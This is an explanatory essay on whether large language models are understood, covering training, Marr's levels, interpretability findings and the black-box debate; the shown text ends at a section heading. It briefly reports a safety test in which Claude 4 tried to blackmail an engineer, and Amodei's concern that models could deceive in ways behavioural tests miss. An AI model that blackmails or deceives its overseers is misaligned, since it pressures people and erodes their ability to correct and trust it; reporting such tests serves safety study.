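# Is the behaviour of large language models a mystery, or is it explained by patterns learned from data?

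## How a language model is made, and what it could mean to explain one

A large language model is a neural network, a program made of a great many simple arithmetic steps. It takes in a piece of text and computes how probable each possible next word is. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Engineers design the network, but an automatic procedure sets the billions of numbers inside it by adjusting them over trillions of words of text. The finished model can write software and solve olympiad problems in mathematics, though nobody programmed those abilities one by one. People disagree about how much of a model's behaviour can be explained by how it was built. Some hold that nobody understands it, and others that no mystery remains. Following this disagreement requires knowing how a model works and what might count as an explanation of it.

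### From a sentence to probabilities

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) introduces the subject with the unfinished sentence "So long and thanks for". The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are single tokens, but longer words may split in odd places. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces these with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*).

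From there on everything is arithmetic. Each token's number picks out a vector, a long list of numbers that stands for the token inside the network. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation called attention mixes information from the earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a further operation transforms every vector on its own. Keller and Eisenmann illustrate this with the word "bat". Its vector may start out with features of both the animal and the sport, and if "baseball" stands earlier in the text, the attention layers may remove the animal. After the last layer, one more multiplication yields a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. (The figures are simplified. A real model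 leaves a sliver of probability for each of the many thousands of other tokens.)

One such run, from input text to a probability for every possible next token, is called a forward pass. To produce text, the program picks a token at random, weighted by probability, appends it to the text and runs the network again. If it picks "all", the next pass gives "the" a probability of 0.77. A page-long answer takes hundreds of passes.

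A network's architecture is the fixed design of its layers and the operations they perform. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that the layers multiply by. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. The same architecture filled with random parameters produces gibberish, so the difference between a useful model and a useless one of the same design must lie in the parameters. Jurafsky and Martin note that prompting a model changes the context and the intermediate results, but not the parameters.

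### Training and the loss

Training starts with random parameters and a large store of text. The program runs a forward pass on a passage and checks the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answer. The penalty for each token is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is that probability. A probability of 1/8 gives a penalty of 3 bits, because 1/8 is (1/2)³. A probability of 1/1000 gives about 10 bits, 1/2 gives 1 bit, and 1 gives zero. The average penalty over many tokens is the loss.

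The program then calculates, for every parameter, whether a slight increase or decrease would lower the loss, and shifts each one a little in that direction. Training consists of repeating this with new passages a very large number of times. In *microgpt*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy fits both training and text generation into 200 lines of Python, and describes everything else in a production system as a matter of efficiency. His toy model has only 27 tokens, so blind guessing gives a loss of log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. After 1,000 training steps the loss is about 3.4 bits, converted from the natural logarithms Karpathy uses, according to a passage from the post that a reader copied into b44's *Show HN* thread. That is about the loss from guessing blindly among eleven tokens.

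The loss also measures how well the model could compress a text. A coding scheme can give short codes to the tokens that the model finds probable and longer codes to the rest. An efficient scheme uses three binary digits, or bits, for a token of probability 1/8. With Jurafsky and Martin's figures, "all" takes about 1.2 bits and the "the" after it about 0.4, for a total of about 1.6. Anyone with the same model can reverse the scheme and recover the text exactly. The loss in bits per token is therefore the average length per token of the compressed text, not counting the size of the model itself.

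Training has converged when the loss has stopped falling appreciably, and someone has to judge when that is. The loss on fresh text still does not reach zero, because several different words can follow a phrase like "thanks for". Engineers may stop a run while the loss is still falling slowly, so a finished model has not necessarily converged.

This long run of next-token prediction is called pretraining. The resulting model continues text, and may well continue a question with more questions. Post-training then shapes it into an assistant. Keller and Eisenmann describe the usual ingredients: examples of instructions with good responses, further training on human ratings of the model's outputs, and training that makes it write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Pretraining uses far more text than post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models whose makers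 publish their training data, puts pretraining for the 7-billion-parameter version at 5.93 trillion tokens, with another 150 billion in two shorter stages that follow. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training at 45 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the pretraining text. Token counts are a poor guide to influence, though, because much of what a user notices about an assistant, including the fact that it answers at all, comes from post-training.

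### Memorisation and generalisation

Training changes the parameters in whatever way lowers the loss, which can produce either memorisation or generalisation. An example of memorisation is storing a customer's order number that appears in one training document, which lowers the loss on that document and no other. Generalisation occurs when the parameters come to reflect a broader pattern, such as that an answer tends to follow a question. This lowers the loss on a vast number of documents, including ones outside the training set. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. Even if that exact question never occurred in the training text, similar questions about other authors almost certainly did, and so did a great deal about Darwin.

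*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) formally defines memorisation as the information a model holds about a specific dataset, and generalisation as the information it holds about the process that generates data of that sort. These definitions differ slightly from everyday usage. For example, the fact that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own* appears in many documents, so knowing it helps a model predict new text. To that extent it counts as generalisation, even if the network stores it in something close to an entry in a list, whereas most people would say that they had memorised it.

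Memorising the training text and learning general patterns from it both lower the loss on that text. To distinguish them, engineers keep some text out of training and measure the loss on that too. If the loss keeps falling on the training text but stalls on the held-out text, the model is memorising. This test works only if the held-out text is really new to the model. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, matched people on published tests of the ability to track what others believe, which its training data probably included. On a set that other researchers wrote from scratch, it scored about 10 percentage points below people. The two sets also differ in other ways, so memorisation may not account for the whole gap, but researchers could not have found the gap with the published tests alone.

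### Marr's three levels

Whether this account of how people make a model also explains the model depends on what an explanation has to contain. Many writers on the question borrow a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who introduces it with a supermarket cash register (Marr 1982). The computational level, or goal, is what the register does and why. It adds, because addition is the operation that fits our rules for combining prices. The level of representation and algorithm, or the algorithm for short, is how the register represents numbers and what procedure it applies to them, for instance adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The level of hardware implementation, or implementation, is the physical device that carries out the procedure.

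Marr describes the levels as coupled "only loosely". Several algorithms can serve one goal, and one algorithm can run on very different hardware. For example, a child with a pencil may add by the same steps as a cash register. So someone who knows the goal and the hardware may still not know the algorithm.

A chess program shows why that matters. Its goal is to choose winning moves, and its implementation is a particular chip running particular instructions. You could know both without knowing how many moves ahead it looks, or whether it looks ahead at all instead of relying on rules of thumb about strong positions. That information would help an opponent, because a program that searches four moves deep can lose to a trap that closes on the sixth, while a program that relies on rules of thumb will have other weaknesses. Marr observes more generally that different algorithms tend to fail in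 very different ways when conditions push them to their limits, so failures are good evidence about which algorithm is at work.

Reading the code of a conventional chess program shows whether it looks ahead, because a programmer wrote the search. Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, is built around a neural network that takes in a board and gives a probability for each legal move. The complete engine adds a conventional search, but the network plays well without it, and nobody wrote a look-ahead procedure into the network. Its training rewarded agreement with the results of a search, which it might have achieved by looking ahead or just by recognising promising positions, so researchers had to run experiments to find out. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, trained a small auxiliary program, called a probe, to predict the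 best move two turns ahead from the network's internal vectors, and it was right 92% of the time. They also found that the vector for the square where that later move would land had an unusually large effect on the move the network chose now. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the range to seven moves, counting both players' moves, though the signal for the seventh was weak. How much the later moves mattered varied with the type of position. The network therefore has no single look-ahead distance, which nobody would have learned from the rules of chess or the wiring diagram.

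The goal of pretraining a language model is to predict the next token. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, regard this goal as the part that researchers understand well, because people wrote it down. It is less obvious which level of analysis the forward pass belongs to. Keller and Eisenmann call its series of matrix multiplications a well-defined algorithm, and in the ordinary computing sense it is one. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, counts the same multiplications as implementation. Kelly's usage is more helpful, because the multiplications take the same form in every model of a given architecture, trained or untrained. They therefore cannot by themselves explain what a trained model does. Under Kelly's usage, the algorithmic level covers what the vectors represent and the procedure the trained parameters carry out on them.

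### Four senses of "understand"

People who disagree about whether anyone understands language models often mean different things by the word.

Some people take explaining a language model to mean knowing its parts: the architecture, the training objective, the arithmetic of a forward pass and the parameter values. In this sense, the engineers clearly understand their models. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott notes in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* that even for a closed product like ChatGPT, OpenAI's staff presumably know these details between them, though outsiders lack some of them.

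Others think we understand a model only when we can name the procedure it follows, which is an explanation at Marr's algorithmic level. Trott's own example of what is missing is at this level, since researchers can print out every weight and still not know how those weights produce a given behaviour. Kelly argues that the phrase "pattern matching" does not supply the procedure, because it describes the task and gives almost no information about the algorithm.

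One may also want to trace an output to its causes in the training data. When a model answers "Darwin" to the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the source might be one page containing that question, thousands of pages that mention the man and the book together, or, most likely, some mixture. The strict way to find out is to remove the suspected pages, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes, which is a great deal of work for one answer. It also requires the training text, which many of the leading companies do not release, as Ku and colleagues point out.

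And some people mean that we can predict what a model will do with an input nobody has tried.

Success in one of these senses does not guarantee success in another. Ku and colleagues describe a prediction that McCoy and others made from the training objective, without knowing the procedure. A model trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a common string, even in tasks where frequency should not matter. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

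Leela is the reverse case, because researchers can name a procedure it uses but its behaviour does not follow from that procedure. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out which move the network would have chosen after each of its layers. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which the right move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not at the end. The look-ahead worked much as it does in the puzzles that Leela solves, but the late layers favoured safe play. In about two thirds of the puzzles the final choice was a quiet move, although the solution was usually a check or a capture. When the researchers adjusted the network to counter that preference, it found the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles. Someone who knew only that Leela's look-ahead had found the winning move would have predicted the wrong move in every one of these puzzles.

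## The view that nobody understands how language models work

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote that outsiders are often alarmed to learn "that we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and that they are right to be. He did not mean that Anthropic's engineers are unsure how to build Claude.

*Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* (Ruthenis, 2023), a post on the internet forum LessWrong, argues more specifically that researchers know the architecture and a fair amount about how training behaves, but not which algorithms a trained model carries out in its forward pass. In Marr's terms, this gap is at the algorithmic level, where researchers have only some guesses and some hard-won findings from interpretability, the research that examines a network's internals to find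 out what they compute.

### The argument

People who hold this view rarely set it out formally, but their reasoning comes to roughly this:

1. What a model does with an input depends on its parameters.
2. No person chose the parameters.
3. Nobody can read a procedure off them.
4. So nobody can say why the model does what it does.

Hardly anyone disputes that behaviour depends on the parameters.

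Amodei compares a language model with ordinary software to show that no person chose the model's words. If a character in a video game speaks a line, or a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, a programmer put that there. Nobody put in the words a model produces when it summarises a financial document. Amodei quotes his co-founder Chris Olah, who says such systems are "grown more than they are built". Engineers pick the architecture, the kind of data and the training method, and training determines the details. One reader of Ruthenis's post objected that companies do put some behaviour in, such as ChatGPT's refusals. That is fair, but companies do this through further training, without choosing the parameters that produce the behaviour.

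*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, to explain why it matters who chose the numbers in a model. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained every number in it, because they would not have added a part without knowing what it did. Training, by contrast, produces a working model without an explanation of how it works. Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, points out that this is odd, because people normally reverse engineer a product when its makers will not tell them how it works, whereas here the makers have to reverse engineer their own product.

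The main argument for this view is that nobody can read a procedure off the parameters. Gyges asked Claude for a poem in trochaic hexameter and got one about bees that mentioned clover. Some of this was easy to explain, since the request specified the meter and the training data included poems about bees. Gyges could not say what inside the network produced this particular poem. Each word depended on every word of the request, the words already written, a small random factor and the exact values of a vast number of parameters. A computer can trace those dependencies, but according to Gyges the full trace is usually too much to take in and a summary of it too coarse to be informative.

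Taken literally, though, the claim is false, because researchers do sometimes recover part of a procedure. They used probes to find look-ahead in Leela, for example, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe another case. In 2024 people noticed that chatbots would say that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Transluce, an independent research lab, had been studying the activations (the numbers that a forward pass produces on its way to an answer) of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. For each place where an activation can occur, its researchers had recorded which sentences made the activation largest, and they had trained a second model to summarise the results in English. When they asked Llama whether 9.11 or 9.9 was bigger, some of the strongest activations were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. As a date or a Bible verse, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed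 those activations, the model gave the right answer.

Yudkowsky recalls applauding hard, because he had never seen anyone find a faulty influence inside a language model and remove it. He notes that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program. The argument still holds despite such cases if its proponents say "hardly ever" instead of "nobody", and most of them would accept the change.

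If someone asks why Claude wrote a poem about bees in hexameter, "because I asked for hexameter" and "because there are poems about bees in the training data" are both true answers. The argument shows only that we usually lack a third kind of answer, which would describe the procedure Claude used to produce the poem.

Amodei goes further and argues that because researchers cannot understand a model's mechanisms, they cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour and so struggle to rule it out. The four steps are not enough to support this claim. Researchers predicted from the training objective that GPT-4 would count to 30 more reliably than to 29, without knowing the procedure it uses to count. Still, predicting an average error rate is much easier than ruling out a rare and deliberate deception, which worries Amodei most. He says behavioural tests are a weak way to detect such deception,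 just as asking people whether they are terrorists is a weak way to find terrorists.

He adds that where the law requires lenders to explain their mortgage decisions, they may be unable to use a model whose decisions nobody can explain.

### Bridges, cabbages and drugs

Language models are not the only useful things whose makers cannot fully explain them. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) tries to persuade both sides to stop arguing about the phrase "black box", and compares how long it takes to explain the behaviour of different systems. If a model reliably outputs "apple" after a certain prompt, he estimates that a satisfying explanation of why it did not output "banana" might take decades of work. If an aeroplane tends to pitch left in unusually low air pressure, its designers could probably find out why fairly quickly.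 The programmers who maintain the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, can often explain an odd behaviour within minutes. Some bugs take years to understand, but Byrnes suggests that they make good stories partly because they are so rare.

A breeder who selects cabbages for low water use may notice that the stalks have come out a strange colour and have no idea why. Finding out might take decades. Many drugs work, but nobody knows why, even after extraordinary efforts to find out.

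In the comments under Ruthenis's post a few weeks later, Byrnes used these examples to distinguish two classes of artefact. When bridges, planes, the Linux kernel or old-fashioned AI programs with hand-written rules behave oddly, someone can usually explain why on request. Nobody can do this for the second class, which includes plant varieties, most drugs and trained neural networks.

Farmers and doctors have long relied on things they could not explain, which weakens Amodei's claim that this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Such a lack of understanding is unusual in software, though, and that may be enough for his argument.

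The line between the classes is not sharp, however. One commenter pointed out that the ranking algorithms of the big technology companies may be too complex for any one person to understand fully. Another asked where understanding stops between linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, and GPT-4. A commenter replied that it fades gradually and is already limited in networks of more than two or three layers, and roughly estimated that GPT-4 has about a hundred.

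Byrnes brought up the classes to object to Ruthenis's wording. Byrnes thought that someone who told the public we have no idea how neural networks, plant varieties or most drugs work would have a technical point. But the message would be at least a little misleading, Byrnes argued, because most people eat cabbage and take medicine without alarm.

Ruthenis replied that things in the same class need not be equally safe. Learning that an AI belongs in the same class as cabbages should make people somewhat more worried about it, but not necessarily exactly as worried as they are about cabbages. Other commenters gave reasons to treat the cases differently. A drug endangers only those who take it, and a new cabbage will not resist control in ways that plants don't already. People have also bred plants for thousands of years, which rules out many dangers even if nobody understands the mechanism,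 and language models have no comparable record. We can therefore use Byrnes's classes to predict what sort of explanation to expect, but we need a separate argument to establish how dangerous it is to lack one.

### How much ignorance do they claim?

"Nobody understands language models" can mean that they are a complete mystery. It can also mean that we know how they are made and what they are trained to do, but know little about the procedures they use. Nearly all of these authors defend the second, more modest claim once they go into detail.

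Ruthenis says "no idea" in the title and again in the post, but also lists what researchers do know and concludes that they have nothing even remotely like a full understanding. Amodei says "no idea" too, but qualifies it with "at a specific or precise level". In a footnote, he groups AI models with economies and snowflakes as systems that we understand in principle but not in detail. Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No" to the question in their title, but concede that the architecture and the arithmetic in some sense fully explain what a model does. They object that this is the wrong sort of explanation, like answering a question about how a car's differential lets two wheels turn at different speeds with a lecture on quantum fields.

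Ruthenis writes in a footnote that, by default, we have little more insight into a model's algorithms than into a homomorphically encrypted computation to which we lack the key. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on scrambled data without unscrambling it, so someone can watch every operation and learn nothing about what it means. If Leela's vectors were like that, no probe could have read a later move from them. The comparison is stronger than the post needs. It fits a model that nobody has examined yet, but it wrongly suggests that examining one would be hopeless.

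Soares had made a related complaint earlier in 2023, when he argued that AI was no longer a science. He said the field's early researchers tried and failed to develop a theory of how minds work, and their successors got better results by training enormous networks on enormous amounts of data, without anyone having to understand the result. He exempted the people working on interpretability. Some readers thought he had it backwards, since researchers finally have working machines to study. One said it was like claiming that aerodynamics stopped being a science when people started building planes. A defender of Soares answered that the Wright brothers understood flight much better than anyone understands language models.

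His account of what understanding would look like is more useful than the history. Researchers who understood a model could write small programs by hand that do some of what it learned to do, and could predict its strange failures before anyone ran into them. The Transluce repair does not meet that standard, because users found the mistake about 9.11 first. The prediction about GPT-4's counting arguably meets the second half, though nobody had to look inside the network to make it. According to a paraphrase of Soares's views posted in the discussion, he meant that we are very far from understanding these networks as well as a typical engineered system, not the stronger claim that we have literally zero understanding of them.

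Estimates of how far interpretability still has to go are guesses. Yudkowsky and Soares put it between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to what the big problems in AI would require. They also say that it has reached less than a thousandth of the understanding that Deep Blue's builders had of their machine, and admit that they did not calculate that figure. Their first estimate spans a factor of a hundred, so it is better read as an expression of pessimism than as a measurement.

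The authors also disagree about whether this ignorance will last. Amodei thought in 2025 that the field was on the verge of solving the problem, and said he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, but he feared that powerful AI would arrive first. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that interpretability will catch up at all, because each new generation of models is so much more complex than the last.

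Gyges also raises the possibility that some models have no explanation simpler than themselves. If training left no redundancy in a network, the only correct account of what it does would be the whole network, which no one could hold in mind. Present networks are probably not like this. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* reports that researchers have found many separate clusters of components inside a model doing the same thing. This duplication makes the network harder to analyse, but it also means a shorter description of the network exists.

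The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made the opposite exaggeration in 2023, when it told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. It later told the UK Parliament the same. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on the internal mechanisms of models, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. Yudkowsky and Soares also quote the programmer John Carmack, who signed the statement, as saying that he had not proofread it and that it was "clearly incorrect".

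### What the public assumes

Even if the authors mostly hold the modest view, they keep using the words of the strong one. Ruthenis openly explains why in a post that is partly advice to campaigners, who get about five words per message. The post recommends "Powerful AIs Are Black Boxes" as a message that could build support for regulation.

Several commenters thought this sacrificed accuracy. One of them, 1a3orn, argued that "understand" is a vague word and that political use would make it vaguer. Another said the dispute was more about messaging than about facts, and suggested asking separately how well we understand AI, how well the public thinks we do, and how best to correct the difference. A third thought even "we know very little" had become too gloomy, citing a mathematical theory of training. Researchers used to be puzzled that training runs with quite different final parameters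 tend to reach about the same loss. According to the theory, this is partly because many of those sets of parameters are rearrangements of one another. This is real progress in understanding how training finds parameters, which Ruthenis had already listed among the things we partly understand, but it does not explain what a particular set of parameters computes.

Ruthenis's main defence of the slogan was that it corrects a false belief. Ruthenis argued that most people have no specific ideas about AI, so they fall back on what they know about software, which people write. They assume that somebody programmed and understands everything ChatGPT can do. In this account, much of their comfort with AI depends on that assumption.

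One commenter in the thread doubted that the public thinks about software at all, citing a relative who edits photographs for a living and regularly meets customers who do not know what a file is. The commenter argued that such people already see every computer as a magic box, so hearing that AI is one too would change nothing. Ruthenis admitted to having no hard data and asked whether any polls existed.

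In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults, and *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses the answers. Asked how AI systems learn to write, 39% correctly said that they read huge amounts of text, but 33% thought that programmers wrote rules for how to write, and 23% that people typed in answers to millions of questions. So more than half believed that people supplied the rules or answers by hand, which is close to what Ruthenis suspected. Asked what an AI does when it responds to a prompt, 45% wrongly said that it looks up the exact answer in a database. Only 28% said that it guesses the next words from patterns it has learned, and regular users did no better.

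The survey supports Ruthenis on how people think AI is made, but it had no question about whether they think anyone understands AI. Someone who knows that ChatGPT learned from text may still assume that OpenAI could explain any answer it gives. Another commenter proposed a five-word message, "AIs are trained, not designed". This would correct the mistake that the survey found, but it doesn't cover how much researchers know.

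### The view in 2025 and 2026

Researchers and journalists have kept repeating this view, often comparing models to things people grow. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that a gardener can water a tomato plant and weed around it without having any idea how it works. According to the article, even a complete record of every component's activity does little to help predict how a model will respond to a new prompt. Wattenberg also told the magazine that the field is well ahead of where it was five years earlier.

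News reports tend to be less careful. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) opens with the "indisputable truth" that AI companies "don't know exactly why or how" their models work. With the word "exactly", this is close to what researchers say, but by the end the column drops that qualification and says that models make things up and threaten people, "and no one knows why". The threats refer to a safety test in which Claude 4, after reading fictional emails, tried to blackmail an engineer over an affair, and Anthropic was unsure why. The column has better evidence in a 2024 quote from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was in a position to know and admitted that "we certainly have not solved interpretability". It also quotes ChatGPT on how opaque ChatGPT is. A model's description of itself is weak evidence, although a person at OpenAI confirmed that this one was accurate.

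Jeffrey reports in the 2026 news article *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms* that models have become so vast that their developers "no longer fully understand how they work". The words "no longer" wrongly imply that they once did. Size makes the problem worse, but the main cause is that people grow these models instead of building them, as Josh Batson of Anthropic puts it in the same article.

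In November 2026 the physicist Barak Shoshany gave a university audience a quiz question about which of several groups, from computer scientists and the staff of the big AI companies to the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, fully understands how modern AI works. His answer was that AIs are black boxes and no one fully understands them. Henry (2026), who was at the same event to give a talk arguing that AI is not a black box, agrees in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* that nobody fully understands a language model, but objects that "black box" also suggests nobody can look inside one. That is true for a customer who can only send and receive text. Anyone who has the parameters can read the model's internal state layer by layer, far more completely than a neuroscientist can read even a mouse's brain, as Byrnes had noted. Henry compares understanding a language model to understanding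 *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. Biologists have had its complete wiring diagram since the 1980s but still argue about what the wiring does.

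## The view that there is no mystery

Other writers deny that language models are mysterious, but they give two different reasons, which people often conflate. Some say we know the mechanism because people designed it. Others concede that nobody can follow a forward pass in detail, but think this matters little because a model's behaviour follows fairly regularly from the text it learned from. You can hold either view without the other, and they conflict over how well we understand the mechanism.

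### Knowing the mechanism

*Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel, 2026) contains the fullest statement of this position. Guest and colleagues object to extending mysterianism, the philosophical view that people cannot understand the human mind, to machines that people built. They call it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to claim that nobody knows how neural networks work, or that networks are black boxes.

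They list three things that we know about a network: its structure, because engineers designed it; its purpose; and the mathematical function it is trained to approximate, which pairs each input with the output the network should give. In a language model, that function maps a piece of text to the probabilities of each possible next token.

All three claims are true, but in Marr's terms they leave out the algorithm, since the structure belongs to the implementation and the other two items belong to the goal. The word "approximate" also matters, because knowing the target does not tell us how a particular network misses it. Knowing that Leela was trained to choose good moves, for example, could not have told anyone that in thousands of puzzles its middle layers rank the winning move first and its late layers do not.

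Guest and colleagues know Marr's scheme but call laws that bridge its levels "impossible in principle", for brains as well as machines, in a passage quoted in a computer scientist's 2026 reply to them. They connect this with a puzzle from Leibniz, who imagined walking around inside a thinking machine as if it were a mill and finding only parts that push one another, never a perception. The computer scientist answers that the puzzle is about thoughts and feelings, and that someone can look for an algorithm without looking for either. The work on Leela supports this answer, because researchers linked the network's vectors to a look-ahead procedure without needing to decide whether Leela perceives anything.

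Guest and colleagues also argue that models are not unusual in being unpredictable, since all computational systems, "from pendulums to databases", do things that we cannot predict or control. A double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another, obeys a few well-known equations, but a tiny difference in how you release it soon leads to completely different swings. Nobody concludes from this that physicists do not understand pendulums, so the comparison is a good reply to anyone who infers ignorance from unpredictability alone. It does not answer Ruthenis, who complains that training produced a procedure and nobody knows what it is. Physicists wrote down the pendulum's equations, and no one suspects that it follows a further procedure they have missed.

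Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, applies the same premise to intelligence. Chen and colleagues had argued in the journal that language models' behaviour already shows human-level intelligence. Vannacci objects that this treats both people and models as black boxes, when only people are. In Vannacci's view, intelligence is the only explanation we have for what people do, but what models do can be explained as the result of "statistical optimization of token prediction". Vannacci grants that the steps behind an output are hard to retrace, but holds that establishing a machine's general intelligence would require behaviour that its known mechanism cannot fully account for.

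But "mechanism" could mean two things. If it means the whole forward pass with all its parameters, it accounts for every output any model could produce, so no behaviour could pass Vannacci's test. A person could not pass it either, if someone had a complete physical description of the brain. If it means only that training optimised the model to predict tokens, it explains too little, because the same is true of models that can barely finish a sentence and models that solve olympiad problems. Natural selection similarly explains why animals have traits that helped their ancestors reproduce, but nobody could work out from this alone how a bat finds a moth in the dark.

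The computer scientist Matt Welsh wrote in 2023 that "nobody actually understands how large AI models work". Robin K. Hill, a lecturer at the University of Wyoming, answered in Communications of the ACM that deep learning is "a complex data-gobbling number-crunching white box". Hill thinks it looks mysterious because people search it for their own concepts, such as separate components for wet noses, ears and fur in a network that recognises dogs. Nothing in the training required the network to use those features, and people may not use them either. Someone might recognise a dog by its gait or the tilt of its head, and mention the nose only when asked. Hill points out that Western societies once explained personality by blood, bile and phlegm, and asks how surprised we would be to find those in a network.

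This warning is useful because failing to find a human concept in a network is not evidence that anything strange is going on. But Hill's further claim that "we know exactly how deep learning works" does not follow. If a network relies on a feature that people have no word for, there is still a fact about which feature it is, and that feature may determine whether the network mistakes a fox for a dog. Searching for familiar concepts is also sometimes useful. Transluce found activations in Llama associated with dates and Bible verses, and suppressing them corrected the answer about 9.11.

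### Why would experts say otherwise?

Anyone who holds that the mechanism is known has to explain why so many experts, including people who build the models, say that nobody understands it. Guest and colleagues offer what philosophers call an error theory, an account of why people keep asserting something false. They argue that "understanding" is not a technical term in this debate, and that people have taken over the word to sell AI by mystifying it. AI sounds more impressive when its makers say they can't explain it than when they describe it as a long series of multiplications.

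Some of this surely happens. An executive who hints at an unfathomable digital mind may be hoping for a higher valuation, and some enthusiasts conclude that a model may well be conscious because nobody knows how it works. But companies can also have a commercial reason to say that models are understood. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, told two governments that the black-box problem was solved. Amodei, who sells a model, volunteered that lenders may be unable to use one because nobody can explain its decisions, an admission that could put off customers. Ruthenis was looking for slogans in favour of regulation.

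The motives for making the claim are not evidence about whether it is true. The complaint that the word is vague is more persuasive than the accusation about selling, but it also applies to Guest and colleagues' statement that experts "do indeed grasp the computational properties of these systems". If grasping a system means knowing its structure, its purpose and the function it approximates, they are right and Ruthenis could agree with them, though whether that knowledge is enough remains in dispute.

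### The network as a database

Guest and colleagues do think we are ignorant of the data. In a passage that the critic quotes, they say they mean the data a model holds, whether intact or compressed with some loss of detail. They compare networks to databases and write that both "exclusively house data". One of their examples is a library of paper documents that someone digitises so that readers can search it with a query language. The documents are what deserve study, not the paper or the query language. By the same reasoning, someone puzzled by a language model should study the text it was trained on and the world that the text came from.

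Daniela Tafani, who circulated the preprint on an Italian mailing list, summarised Guest and colleagues there as arguing that fitting a statistical model to data never explains the data, whether the model is a simple regression or a huge network. A fitted model can show how variables relate, on this view, but a theory of why they do has to come from science. A reader on the list also quoted their claim that what has changed in AI is the amount of data, which grew from nine thousand data points in 1988 to the 14 million of ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, and then to nearly everything people have put on the internet.

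Scientists should take the warning about theories seriously, because a model that predicts English sentences is not a theory of English. But Ruthenis and Amodei never claimed that it was. They want an explanation of the model, and do not expect the model to explain anything.

The same reader, Antonio, objected to the comparison with databases. A database can find a record among billions instantly, whereas even the toy language model he had written for teaching needs thousands of matrix multiplications to produce text. Antonio concluded that large networks are comprehensible but not reproducible, because nobody can repeat the training at home. The obstacle there is money, and a rich enough laboratory could repeat the training. His remark about multiplications is more interesting, because a lookup table finds a saved entry while a network computes its answer. The comparison therefore works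 only if this computation is an elaborate way of looking things up.

The best-known expression of the idea that language models recombine patterns from their training data is in a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from that data, "without any reference to meaning". ("Stochastic" means involving chance.) The paper argues that a language pairs forms with meanings, that training supplies only the forms, and that a model has no listener in mind and nothing it intends to communicate. Readers supply the meaning, because they automatically guess at a writer's beliefs and intentions when they see fluent text. If a chatbot says it had orange juice for breakfast, the sentence makes sense to them, although nobody drank any juice. The paper mainly warns about harms,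 such as biased text for which nobody is accountable, and it calls what models learn about the structure of language an interesting question. People who cite it as proof that models do nothing but simple statistics are claiming more than it does.

In 2023 the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to "a blurry JPEG of all the text on the Web". A JPEG saves space by discarding some of a photograph's detail, and Chiang thought ChatGPT kept much of the web's information in a similarly approximate form. But he also wrote that the best way to compress a file of a million worked arithmetic problems would probably be to derive the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program, which could restore every problem in the file and solve new ones too. He did not think the models of the time had reached true understanding, but he left the matter open and suggested a test. A JPEG gets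 worse each time someone resaves it, so the comparison would be stronger if companies refused to train new models on the output of old ones, and weaker if that output became good enough to train on. Developers have since trained models on machine-written text on purpose, sometimes with better results than raw text gives, so by Chiang's test the comparison looks weaker than it did in 2023.

### Why compression brings back the algorithm

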